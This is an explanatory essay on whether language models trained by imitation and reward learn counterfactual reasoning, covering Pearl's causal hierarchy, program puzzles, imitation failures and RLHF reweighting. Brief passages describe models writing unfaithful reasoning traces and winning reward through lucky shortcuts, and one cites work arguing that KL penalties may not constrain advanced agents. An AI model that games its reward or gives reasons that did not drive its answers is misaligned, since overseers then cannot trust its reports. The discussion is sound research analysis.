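# Can language models trained with human feedback learn counterfactual reasoning by copying human reasoning?

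## What counterfactual reasoning is and how language models are trained

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened in a particular case if something about it had been different. For example, a court may consider whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if the driver had stopped at the red light. A language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time. It is first trained on very large amounts of writing, much of which records people reasoning. Developers then adjust the model using scores for its answers, which come from human judgements or an automatic check. The question is whether a model can learn counterfactual reasoning by copying people's reasoning, given that the scores do not include what would have happened otherwise.

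There are decent reasons to expect that language models can learn counterfactual reasoning by copying human reasoning, since people reason this way constantly and write it down. In the Stanford HAI interview *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg argues that people judge causes by imagining what would have happened without the suspected cause, whether they are considering colliding billiard balls or one person helping another. In his example, a small child puts things into the basket at the grocery shop. Her actions show that she intends to help, but whether she actually helped depends on how the trip would have gone without her. Writing that explains or assigns blame is full of such comparisons, and a system that predicts this writing well has presumably learned something about how they work.

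People write down only part of their reasoning. A witness may conclude that speed caused a crash after imagining the car going slower and stopping in time, but write down only the conclusion. A model could learn to produce that conclusion without any equivalent of the witness's mental simulation. Later training might not correct this, because the score depends only on the text the model produces.

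### Three levels of causal question

The standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Association**, written $P(y \mid x)$, concerns what one observation indicates about another. What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
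- **Intervention**, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns what happens if someone sets a thing to a value, with no observed case to stay faithful to. Will aspirin cure a headache?
- **Counterfactuals**, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, look back at a case whose outcome is already in. Was it the aspirin that stopped this headache? Here $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually happened, and the question is how likely $y$ would have been under a different $x$.

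Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions about a system can also answer the lower-level ones, but even perfect experiments don't settle counterfactual questions. As Pearl points out, nobody can rerun a drug trial to see how the people who received the drug would have done without it.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an invented drug at all three levels and reaches a different conclusion about it at each. A quarter of the people in the example have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the rest. Physicians mostly prescribe it when they see a symptom that only resistant people show, so the drug looks excellent in the records, where about 74% of treated patients survive against 32% of untreated ones. But if everybody took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if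 nobody did. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2%. Calculating it requires inferring what sort of people these patients were, and going untreated and then dying is strong evidence of having no resistance.

The calculation needs a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, one for each observed variable, that gives the variable's value from its causes and from background factors that nobody observes, together with a probability for each setting of those background factors. Bareinboim and colleagues write each equation as $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes and $u_i$ for the unobserved part. With such a model in hand, a counterfactual answer takes three steps:

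1. **Abduction** infers the unobserved factors of the case from what happened in it.
2. **Intervention** (many texts say "action") replaces the equation for the thing in question with the new value.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered equations forward, with the inferred factors left as they were.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) relates the steps to the levels. A question is associational if the intervention step is empty, and interventional if only the abduction step is empty. Abduction therefore distinguishes a counterfactual from an intervention, and it is the source of most of the difficulty in testing language models.

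The procedure is hard to use because it requires equations that no one has for most events people argue about. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual within a structural causal model by these three steps, and warns that the answers depend heavily on the exact equations, including how the unobserved factors enter them. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) also cautions that the procedure's prerequisites may limit where it can be applied.

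The second step can be read in two ways. The usual reading keeps the background factors fixed and changes the mechanism, as if someone had set the value by hand. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) examines the other reading, in which the mechanisms stay the same and the background factors must have been different. "Had the thermometer shown 35 degrees, it would have been a hot day" makes sense only on this second reading, because forcing the thermometer to show 35 degrees would not make the day hot. The program tests described next use the usual reading.

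### A program with a hidden number

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, turn the three steps into puzzles about short computer programs. This function is adapted from one of theirs:

```
def f(x):
    r = random.randint(2, 8)
    if x > 15:
        if r < 5:
            return x + r
        else:
            return r * x
    else:
        return r - x
```

The program draws a whole number r between 2 and 8 and combines it with the input x. The number r serves as the unobserved background factor, and the function body is the causal mechanism.

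Suppose first that the solver learns that the draw r was 3. The function returned 23 for an input of 20, and the solver is asked what it would return for an input of 10 with the same r. Since 10 is not above 15, the last line applies, and the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. The solver can work this out from r and the new input without using the earlier run, so the question is interventional, even though its wording may sound counterfactual.

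Now suppose r is hidden, and the solver sees that an input of 20 gave an output of 23. What would the output have been if the input had been 10 and everything else had stayed the same? The solver first has to work backwards from the output to find r, a step called abduction. An input of 20 sends the program into the upper branch, where it either adds r or multiplies by it. No whole number times 20 makes 23, so the program must have added r, and r was 3, which also satisfies the condition r < 5. The solver then changes the input to 10 and runs the function forward through a branch the real run didn't take, which gives −7 again. Without abduction, the solver could say only that the output would be somewhere between −8 and −2.

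Often the evidence fits more than one value of the hidden number r. If the function returned only the remainder after division by 5, and an input of 20 gave 0, then r could have been 5, 6, 7 or 8. If the input had been 16, the output could have been 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a correct answer lists all four. Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately build this kind of ambiguity into their training programs.

Problems in plain language can have the same structure. In one of their word problems, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to find what eleven would have cost. The six discounted trays cost $350.88 before fees, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray, so eleven trays would have cost $648.78. If the problem stated the fee, there would be no need to work backwards from the cost of six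 trays.

Much of the work on "counterfactual" abilities involves no hidden variable. Vashishtha and colleagues give the example of a test that asks a model to add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10. Getting the answer, 100, takes flexibility, but there is no past case to stay faithful to and nothing hidden to infer. By the definitions above, this is an interventional question. A model could score high on such tests and still be very bad at abduction.

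### From predicting text to chasing a score

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model receives a stretch of text and learns to assign high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The model copies people mostly at this stage, since web pages and books contain all sorts of arguments from what happened to what might have happened. The resulting *base model* continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the stages after pretraining, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

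*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen prompts and responses. It is a form of *imitation learning*, which trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behavioural cloning*, trains the system to predict the recorded actions directly. If the responses include *reasoning traces*, which are written intermediate steps that lead to an answer, the model learns to write similar steps.

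The next step is training with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the supervised stage (about 13,000 training prompts) and then ranked alternative outputs from the models (33,000 prompts). The team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that gives a response a single number, higher if people would tend to prefer it. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The score only approximates what people want, and training a model too hard to raise it makes the responses worse,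 so developers add a penalty for diverging from the *reference model*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check of the final answer, such as whether a sum matches the key. Lambert traces the name to his own group's work in late 2024 and credits DeepSeek's R1 model with making the method popular. Developers now use it to produce reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes a typical sequence for its thinking version of SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on preferences between pairs of responses without a separate reward model), then RLVR. The family also has a variant, RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. This skips the deliberate copying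 of traces, but the base model was still trained on whatever human reasoning was in the pretraining text.

Models "trained with human feedback" are now rarely trained on human feedback alone. The last round of DeepSeek's training for R1 combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Some of the recipes Lambert describes up to 2026 end by merging several specialist models into a single student, which again learns by copying, but from models instead of people.

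Researchers disagree about how much of a model's final skill comes from each stage of training. Lambert has argued for what he calls the elicitation view, that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. As developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning, he now expects the view to hold only for lighter post-training. If the view is right about counterfactual reasoning, the skill came from the copied text and the reward only selected it; otherwise, practice under reward built some of the skill.

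### What the score leaves out

A reward model maps text to a number, and none of these scores contains a model of what would have happened otherwise. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes the mapping as compressing a many-sided judgement into one number, and notes that factors outside the problem specification also influence the judges.

Suppose the puzzle with the hidden r gets three responses. The first works out that r was 3 and answers −7. The second assumes without justification that r is 3 and also answers −7. The third never mentions r and answers −5 in confident, well-organised prose. An automatic check of the final answer gives the first two full marks and the third none. A reward model trained on human comparisons might score the first above the second if the people comparing them read the steps. It might also rank the third highest if those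 people were in a hurry.

Counterfactuals play some part in producing the score. In Vashishtha and colleagues' experiments, a computer worked out what would have happened by executing programs, and the results became the answer keys. But this was done before training, and the model receives only whether its answer matched. Most counterfactual questions about real life can't be answered by running a program. One of Pearl's sample questions is whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him, and no one has an answer key for that. A rater who compares two essays on the subject makes her own counterfactual judgement, but the model receives only which essay she preferred.

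A reward may still strengthen counterfactual reasoning. If responses that infer the hidden facts first tend to score better, training will make them more common. But the model has to produce some of these responses before training can reinforce them, and the obvious source is the reasoning it copied from humans.

### Human records and their substitutes

A *human reasoning record* is a reasoning trace left by a person. Some records are worked solutions in textbooks, which usually leave out the false starts. Others are explanations, such as accident reports or judges' reasons, which people write after the event to persuade readers. Think-aloud transcripts record what someone says while working on a problem, so they can include hesitations and dead ends. Ordinary web text presumably contains far more explanations than think-aloud transcripts.

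The contractors' answers for InstructGPT are also human records, but mostly not of reasoning. Ouyang and colleagues classify 45.6% of their comparison prompts as open-ended text generation and 11.2% as brainstorming, and they have no separate category for reasoning problems.

Most relevant experiments don't train models on any of these. Some researchers start from a solver, an ordinary program that searches for the answer, and describe its successive states in words ("r = 2 would give 22, which is too low; r = 3 gives 23, which fits"). Others use traces written by a stronger model. Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen models on the traces of a larger reasoning model. The Olmo 3 thinking models learned from roughly 2.3 million traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Commonly used training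 sets have also shifted from human-written to synthetic examples. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of as few as 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art, whereas large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks.

Replacing human reasoning with traces from DeepSeek-R1 is a bigger change than it looks, because reward has already shaped those traces. DeepSeek began R1's training with more than 100,000 filtered samples from an earlier model that had gone through reinforcement learning, then ran large-scale RLVR. Training a model on R1's output teaches it habits that passed an automatic check, using text that no person wrote. If that works, it shows that a model can acquire a skill from a competent reasoner's written steps. People's own records may not work as well, since they may skip steps that R1 spells out.

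### Three things "learn" could mean

The weakest claim is that a model trained to copy human reasoning can solve new counterfactual problems of the kinds it saw in training. In the program puzzles, these problems use new functions built from the same templates as the training examples.

A stronger claim is that a model can solve problems *out of distribution*, meaning ones that differ in kind from the training examples. Vashishtha and colleagues trained models on programs with simple if-else branches, then tested them on loops, programs with three hidden numbers, and word problems like Ravi's lunch. Copying a stronger model's traces helped a great deal on if-else programs but generalized poorly to the other problems. New kinds of problems are a better test of whether a model has learned the three steps or only patterns that fit one family of programs. The test is imperfect because "different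 in kind" is a matter of degree, and the model's pretraining text may already have included the supposedly new kind.

The third claim is that the model writes a *faithful trace*, one that reflects the computation that produced its answer. A model might write "the output was 23, so r must have been 3" after a shortcut had already given the answer −7. Even if that sentence were correct, it would have played no part in reaching the answer. Such a model could still pass every test of the first two claims. That may be good enough for someone who only wants right answers, but anyone who wants to check a model's judgement by reading its reasons when there is no answer key also needs the third claim to be true.

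## What theory says can be learned by copying a reasoner

A theorem about causal data shows that passive observation alone can't answer counterfactual questions. The theorem covers too few cases to rule out learning counterfactual reasoning from text, even though a language model in training only receives what people wrote and runs no experiments. The harder problems with copying come from the gap between what writers knew and what they wrote.

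### What data can settle

Bareinboim and colleagues call the result the causal hierarchy theorem. It says that knowing every probability at one of Pearl's three levels exactly almost never determines all the answers at the levels above. Here "almost never" means that if one drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. More data or computing power wouldn't help, because several different models fit the data perfectly.

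Two coins are enough to show why. Let X and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let U be hidden. In model A, Y copies U. In model B, Y is "X xor U", which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | U | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither watching nor experimenting can tell model A from model B. Someone who only watches sees each of the four possible pairs of X and Y a quarter of the time in both models. If an experimenter sets X herself, Y is 1 half the time, whichever value she chose and whichever model is true.

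Suppose X was 0 and Y was 1 in one case. In both models this is the second row, so U was 1. If X had been 1 and U had stayed the same, the last row would apply, where Y is 1 in model A and 0 in model B. The two models therefore imply opposite answers to the counterfactual question, even though they match on everything anyone could measure.

Given the data, the probability that Y would have been 0 could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose model B applies to a randomly chosen share q of cases and model A to the rest. That probability is then q, but observations and experiments look the same for every q.

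Bareinboim and colleagues give nearly the same example, of a patient who took a treatment and died, and compare two models of it. In one, the treatment does nothing, so the patient would have died without it too. In the other, the treatment saves half of all patients and kills the other half, so this patient would have lived without it. A perfect trial would find no average effect in either model.

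In some exceptional cases, experiments do settle counterfactuals. If Y always copies X, they settle every counterfactual about the pair. When an effect is strong, they give partial answers. If 90% of people recover with a drug and 10% without it, then at least 80% would recover with it but not without it. Bareinboim and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't rule out causal inference in general, because researchers can often answer higher-level questions from lower-level data by adding assumptions about the mechanism. In the coin example, a one-sentence explanation of the device from the person who built it would be enough to settle the counterfactual.

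### Does the theorem apply to a reader?

The theorem concerns data that the system itself produced, such as the recorded values of X and Y. A description of the device, a report of an experiment, or someone's remark that Y would have been 0 is a different kind of data. This distinction matters a lot for language models because text is full of such statements.

In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with the science journalist Dana Mackenzie, Judea Pearl held that machine learning had not moved past the level of association. When Mackenzie asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) whether ChatGPT had changed this assessment, Pearl said it had, because he hadn't considered that the training text might itself contain causal information. He compared this to learning from teachers who can't experiment and who got their own knowledge from books.

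Pearl tried ChatGPT on an example from the book in which two riflemen fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people. After several prompts, and with the rules of the case spelled out, it answered that the second rifleman would have fired on the same signal, so the prisoner would still be dead. Pearl graded this answer A+.

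Pearl was unconvinced, telling Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, so it would need the same prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. He didn't describe a test of this prediction about transfer. In *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview from The Peterman Post, he calls language models a great surprise but remains sceptical that the approach will lead to general intelligence.

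Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, start from the same loophole in the theorem and reach a harsher conclusion. In their example, a scientist can work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains, or can look it up on Wikipedia. The article is an ordinary observation, but it records a causal fact. They formalise this with a "meta" causal model, one whose plain observations contain answers to interventional questions about another causal model. They conjecture that a language model gets a causal question right only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. On this view, the model can recite causal knowledge but can't produce any. Fine-tuning wouldn't change that, because the recited facts would then come from the fine-tuning set.

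Zečević and colleagues regard proving the conjecture as more or less infeasible, because it would require identifying whatever produced the causal facts in the training data and showing that reciting those facts minimised the error. They tested only whether models give correct answers. One set of 20 questions used chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 45% right, and it got all of them right when the prompt included a few worked examples.

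Zečević and colleagues argue that the improvement doesn't show understanding, because the worked examples give the model a thought process it could simply be mirroring. They compare it to a child who carries out the steps of a sum mechanically. With this comparison they seem to concede more than they intend, since a child who can mechanically do sums she has never seen has learned a procedure and isn't just reciting answers. Even without worked examples, GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of made-up words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", which it can't have learned as facts. But those questions only require linking statements, which is about as easy as causal reasoning gets and needs no abduction.

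The best reply to the sceptics is that text contains ways of reasoning as well as facts. In a LessWrong discussion, *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, one commenter argues that ChatGPT acquires both knowledge and decision-making by imitation, so it can show causal reasoning without having acted in the world during training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues make a related formal argument that a learner can acquire a strategy for running experiments from recordings alone.

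The distinction between facts and procedures also limits what the theorem can show. In the program puzzles of Vashishtha and colleagues, the prompt contains the whole function. The solver knows the mechanism exactly and has to infer only the hidden number, so the theorem has no bearing on whether a model can learn to solve them. The model must learn to work backwards to the hidden number, change the input, and run the function forwards. The limits of causal data don't make it impossible to learn this calculation from examples of people doing it.

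When the prompt doesn't give the mechanism, the theorem still applies, but first to the people whose writing the model copies. A doctor who writes that a patient would have lived without the treatment is assuming something about how the treatment works. If no one knows whether the world is like model A or model B, the doctor is guessing, and a language model that copies the verdict copies the guess. Learning from more doctors won't fix this if they all share the same assumption.

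So far, the favourable evidence from released models doesn't show which of the two camps is right. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce correct causal arguments with high probability on a wide range of tasks, beating the best existing methods. But it studies behaviour, and on familiar topics a model can produce the same behaviour by reciting facts or by applying a learned procedure. Wu and Yu take a middle position in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*. They argue that such models refute Pearl's criticism of AI, but that giving a system a dedicated causal inference engine is still a good idea.

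*Robust agents learn causal world models*, a 2024 paper by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, gives a more precise account of what it means for a system to "have" a causal model. It considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff in an environment that can change in many ways. The paper proves that if the agent's decisions stay close to the best possible under all of these changes, anyone who could query its choices could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. They would vary a change gradually until the agent switches from one choice to another, because the switching point reveals a probability. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more exact the reconstruction.

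If the result applies and Pearl is right that a system lacks a causal model, then he is also right that it won't generalise. But the assumptions are demanding. The agent has to know what has changed. Its decision may affect its payoff but not the other variables. The changes must include interventions on all the variables that matter, and no single decision can be best in every case. A good score on a set of causal questions is far from enough to meet these conditions. Even if they were met, the reconstructed model would only be interventional, and the two-coin example shows that a perfect interventional model can still leave a counterfactual unanswered.

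### Copying someone who knows more

A model can predict human text well without being good at producing it. During prediction, all the preceding words came from a person, but when the model writes, it has to build on its own earlier words and has no access to what a person in its place would have known.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how copying an expert can go wrong even for a perfect predictor. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert is told where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from many recordings of the expert, but the recordings leave out what the expert was told.

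As a predictor the model does very well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own pick like any other recorded move, the same formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1, when the actual chance is only one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

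The model should treat its own pick as an intervention. Its choice, unlike the expert's, didn't depend on where the prize was, so it is no evidence about the boxes. The terms for the choice drop out of the formula, and the probability stays at 1/2. The model can still learn from what happens when it opens the box.

Experience may not correct the mistake. In a longer example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it on 60% of turns, and each of the others on 10%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the imitator also treats its own play as if the expert had made it, the play multiplies those odds by six, so a losing turn doubles them overall.

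Ortega and colleagues simulated this for 20 turns. In one run, the imitator played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. When they treated past plays as interventions, the imitator tried more machines early on and came to favour the best one.

The same thing could happen in a written argument, and it would do the most damage during abduction. Imagine an investigator who examines a wrecked car, writes "the brakes had failed", and then reasons about what would have happened with working brakes. In such reports, that sentence is excellent evidence that the brakes failed, because investigators usually write it after looking. A model that writes a report from a short description of the crash hasn't examined the car, but it may produce the sentence because reports often contain one like it, and then continue as if an investigator had found the fault. Every later step could be valid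 even though the model made up the hidden fact on which the counterfactual depends.

Ortega and colleagues point out that in a conversation with a language model, the user's words are evidence about the user's situation and the model's own words are not, although both use the same vocabulary. They also warn that retraining a model on its own output only confirms its errors.

They propose "counterfactual teaching", which changes who acts during training. The model makes its own move, and the expert then reveals what she would have done in its place, given what she knows. Training raises the probability of the expert's move, but the history continues from the model's move. The model learns what an expert would do on average after moves that weren't based on her knowledge, so it stops treating its own moves as clues to what she knows.

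Recordings alone don't allow this. Once the model makes a different move from the recorded expert, the recording can't show what would happen next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's move doesn't work either, because the prize may have been somewhere else that time. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a collection containing every possible sequence wouldn't solve the problem. Solving it requires assumptions about what the expert knew, and in 2021 they described learning such a model from recordings as an open problem.

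The problem disappears when the expert has no relevant hidden knowledge, and it becomes negligible when that knowledge can be inferred from rich enough observations. A self-contained puzzle meets the first condition fairly well, because the function and the output are in the prompt and a person solving it knows nothing more. Court judgments and medical opinions often don't meet it. Theory therefore gives more reason to expect copied reasoning to work on self-contained problems than on the real-life cases that make counterfactuals interesting.

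### Small slips and misleading cues

Copying can fail even without hidden information, because occasional errors add up over a long reasoning trace. If a model writes each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of an error-free 100-step trace is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 200 steps it is 13%. Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9% raises the chance for 100 steps to about 90%.

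The number of bad steps also depends on how quickly the model recovers from a slip. A 100-step trace contains one bad step on average if the model recovers at once, and about 37 if it never recovers. Recovery is difficult for a pure imitator because the expert seldom made the same mistake, so the training data contain few examples of what to do next. In this unfamiliar situation, the model is more likely to slip again. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this *compounding error* in 2010 and showed that in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

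The standard remedy for compounding error is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the expert shows what to do in the situations that the student actually reaches. This resembles counterfactual teaching, but Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger becomes less useful as the student gets better at predicting the expert. A perfect student wouldn't need DAgger but would still be affected by self-delusion. A larger model with more data should therefore have less trouble with compounding error, while delusions about hidden facts could persist.

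The 37% figure isn't a forecast for real models, because slips aren't independent, some don't affect the answer, and a model that has learned to check its work can catch others. But a model can learn checking by imitation only if the traces show people making mistakes and fixing them.

A third problem is that the imitator may copy the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine call this *causal confusion* in a 2019 paper on imitation learning. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a model trained on them can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. The model scores very well on the recordings but doesn't brake when it drives the car, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A model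 trained with the dashboard covered would drive better, so in this case the extra information does harm.

Written reasoning contains cues that a model can use instead of learning to reason. An article titled "How speed caused the crash" gives its conclusion before any argument, so a model can predict the argument from the title without learning how the skid marks support it. When the model is given a new crash and no title, its best cue is missing. Subtler cues would work the same way. If people mostly write counterfactuals after something has gone wrong, and mostly conclude that it was avoidable, then a model can guess "it would have been avoided" and usually match them without making any inference about the case.

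De Haan and colleagues address this by training a policy that can work with many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then intervening to find the correct one. They either ask the expert about selected situations or let the policy act and measure its reward, and both methods provide information that the recordings don't contain. A more varied set of recordings might also help, if it includes enough cases where the cue doesn't predict the correct answer.

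Even a model that copied human reasoning perfectly would be limited by human ability. In the series of posts *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people imitated. They think a model that predicts people could reach substantially more advanced abilities, because it could predict what someone unlike anyone in the data would write, but it still couldn't go beyond what some conceivable human could do. This limit isn't a great concern for everyday counterfactuals, because ordinary people are quite good at them, but it matters more for problems with many hidden factors, where people aren't.

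### What recorded steps add

In theory, recorded reasoning steps can make a problem learnable that would be hopeless to learn from questions and answers alone, although a model can also copy those steps badly.

In one learning problem, each of 100 lights is on or off at random, and the learner must predict whether the number of lights on in a secret subset is odd or even. A large subset is hard to find from only the lights and the correct answers, because no single light is correlated with the answer, and neither is any group of lights except the exact subset. There are about $10^{30}$ candidates. Algebra can solve the problem if the data contain no errors, but neural networks learn by making small adjustments that reduce their error, and in this problem no small adjustment reduces it.

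Now suppose each example comes with its working, which shows whether the running result is odd or even after each light. A light counts if the running result flips when that light is on, so the learner can check each of the 100 lights separately instead of searching through a huge number of combinations. One example settles about half the lights. After 20 examples, the chance that any light remains unsettled is about one in 10,000.

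Eran Malach's 2023 paper *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* proves that even very simple next-token predictors, built from linear functions, can learn anything a computer can calculate efficiently, as long as the training data include suitable intermediate steps. Much of the power therefore comes from the data and the step-by-step format rather than the network. Malach also studies how many steps are needed, which he calls *length complexity*, and finds that shorter traces can make learning harder, because each gap between recorded steps has more possible explanations. In the lights example, each gap has 1,024 possible explanations if the record gives the running result only after every tenth light, and about $10^{15}$ if it gives the result only after every fiftieth.

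*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues, compares learning with and without the reasoning steps. They assume that one fixed rule produces each new token from the text so far, and that the last token is the answer. If the learner sees only the answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If it also sees the steps, the number hardly grows, because every step is another example of the same rule. For some kinds of rule, seeing the steps also makes it computationally feasible to find a rule that fits the examples, which is infeasible without them under standard assumptions.

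Abduction looks like a good candidate for this kind of help. In the puzzle where an input of 20 gave 23, a model can learn little from the answer −7 alone about how to find it. A trace that shows one value of r being tested after another breaks the problem into steps that are each easy given the text before them. The same few operations (substitute, calculate, compare) would also work for a different function.

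The theorems, however, apply only when the steps are correct, or nearly so, and complete, meaning that each step follows from the text before it by a rule the learner can represent. A person who works out r = 3 in her head and writes down only the result has left out the steps the learner needed. The guarantees also cover only new problems from the same source as the training problems. They support the claim that copying can teach a model to solve more puzzles of a familiar kind, but they don't extend to programs with loops if the training programs had only if-else branches.

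They also don't guarantee faithful traces in a real language model. Malach's linear predictors are too simple to skip the steps on a hard problem, but a large network can do a lot of calculation before it writes anything.

Writing out every step makes a trace easier to learn from, but it also creates more chances for error. With three hidden whole numbers, each from 2 to 8, there are 343 combinations to try. If one test in a hundred contains a slip, only about 3% of traces that test every combination would be free of errors. A person would rule out most combinations with some algebra, which makes the trace much shorter, but a model can learn that shortcut from the person's trace only if it includes the algebra.

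## What a reward on answers does to copied reasoning

A model that has copied human text can usually produce several kinds of reasoning for the same problem. On the puzzle with the hidden number r, it might work backwards to r on some attempts and guess from how the program looks on others. Reinforcement learning changes how often each kind appears. It may favour careful reasoning only slightly, because a model can sometimes raise its score without changing its method.

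### How the score reweights traces

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, give the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole response including its reasoning, and r is the score. The trained model generates y with probability π(y | x), and the reference model with probability π_ref(y | x). The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, using the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

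Putting both terms under one logarithm gives the solution. The objective equals −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))], which is largest when π is proportional to the expression it is divided by:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. So ideal training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

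If two responses earn the same score, the reward doesn't change their relative frequency after copying. When an automatic check scores only the answer, a trace that infers r and a trace that guesses the answer correctly become more likely by the same factor. A kind of reasoning that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, because the reward only multiplies the reference model's probabilities.

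The penalty can allow large changes in behaviour. With β = 0.1, a model that always gave a response the reference model gives once in 22,000 tries would incur a penalty of about 1, equal to the reward for one right answer. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an advanced agent close to a model that merely predicts trusted behaviour won't reliably constrain it. They say today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory could plausibly matter in practice.

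### A worked example

Suppose 5% of the reference model's traces use abduction, and 90% of those reach the right answer. The other 95% take a shortcut that is right 30% of the time. Overall, the model gets 33% right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Before the reward was applied, 4.5% of responses reached the right answer by abduction, and 28.5% reached it by a shortcut that happened to work. If training on a single prompt can raise or lower the probability of each response separately, both groups grow by the same factor until no wrong answers remain. Responses that used abduction then make up 4.5/33, or 13.6%, of the total.

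Now assume there are many different prompts and the model can't learn which guesses are lucky on which. It can only choose how often to use each method. Abduction earns 0.9 on average and the shortcut 0.3, so the formula gives

$$\frac{0.05\,e^{9}}{0.05\,e^{9}+0.95\,e^{3}} \approx 95.5\%.$$

If the score comes from raters who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, both methods earn the same and nothing changes.

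| What training can do | Traces that use abduction | Right answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 33% |
| Favour single lucky answers to one prompt | 13.6% | almost 100% |
| Only choose a method for many prompts | 95.5% | 87% |
| Raters can't tell right from wrong | 5% | 33% |

The model that learned lucky answers has the best training score, but it mostly uses the wrong method. If it used the same mix of methods on new puzzles, it would get about 38% of them right.

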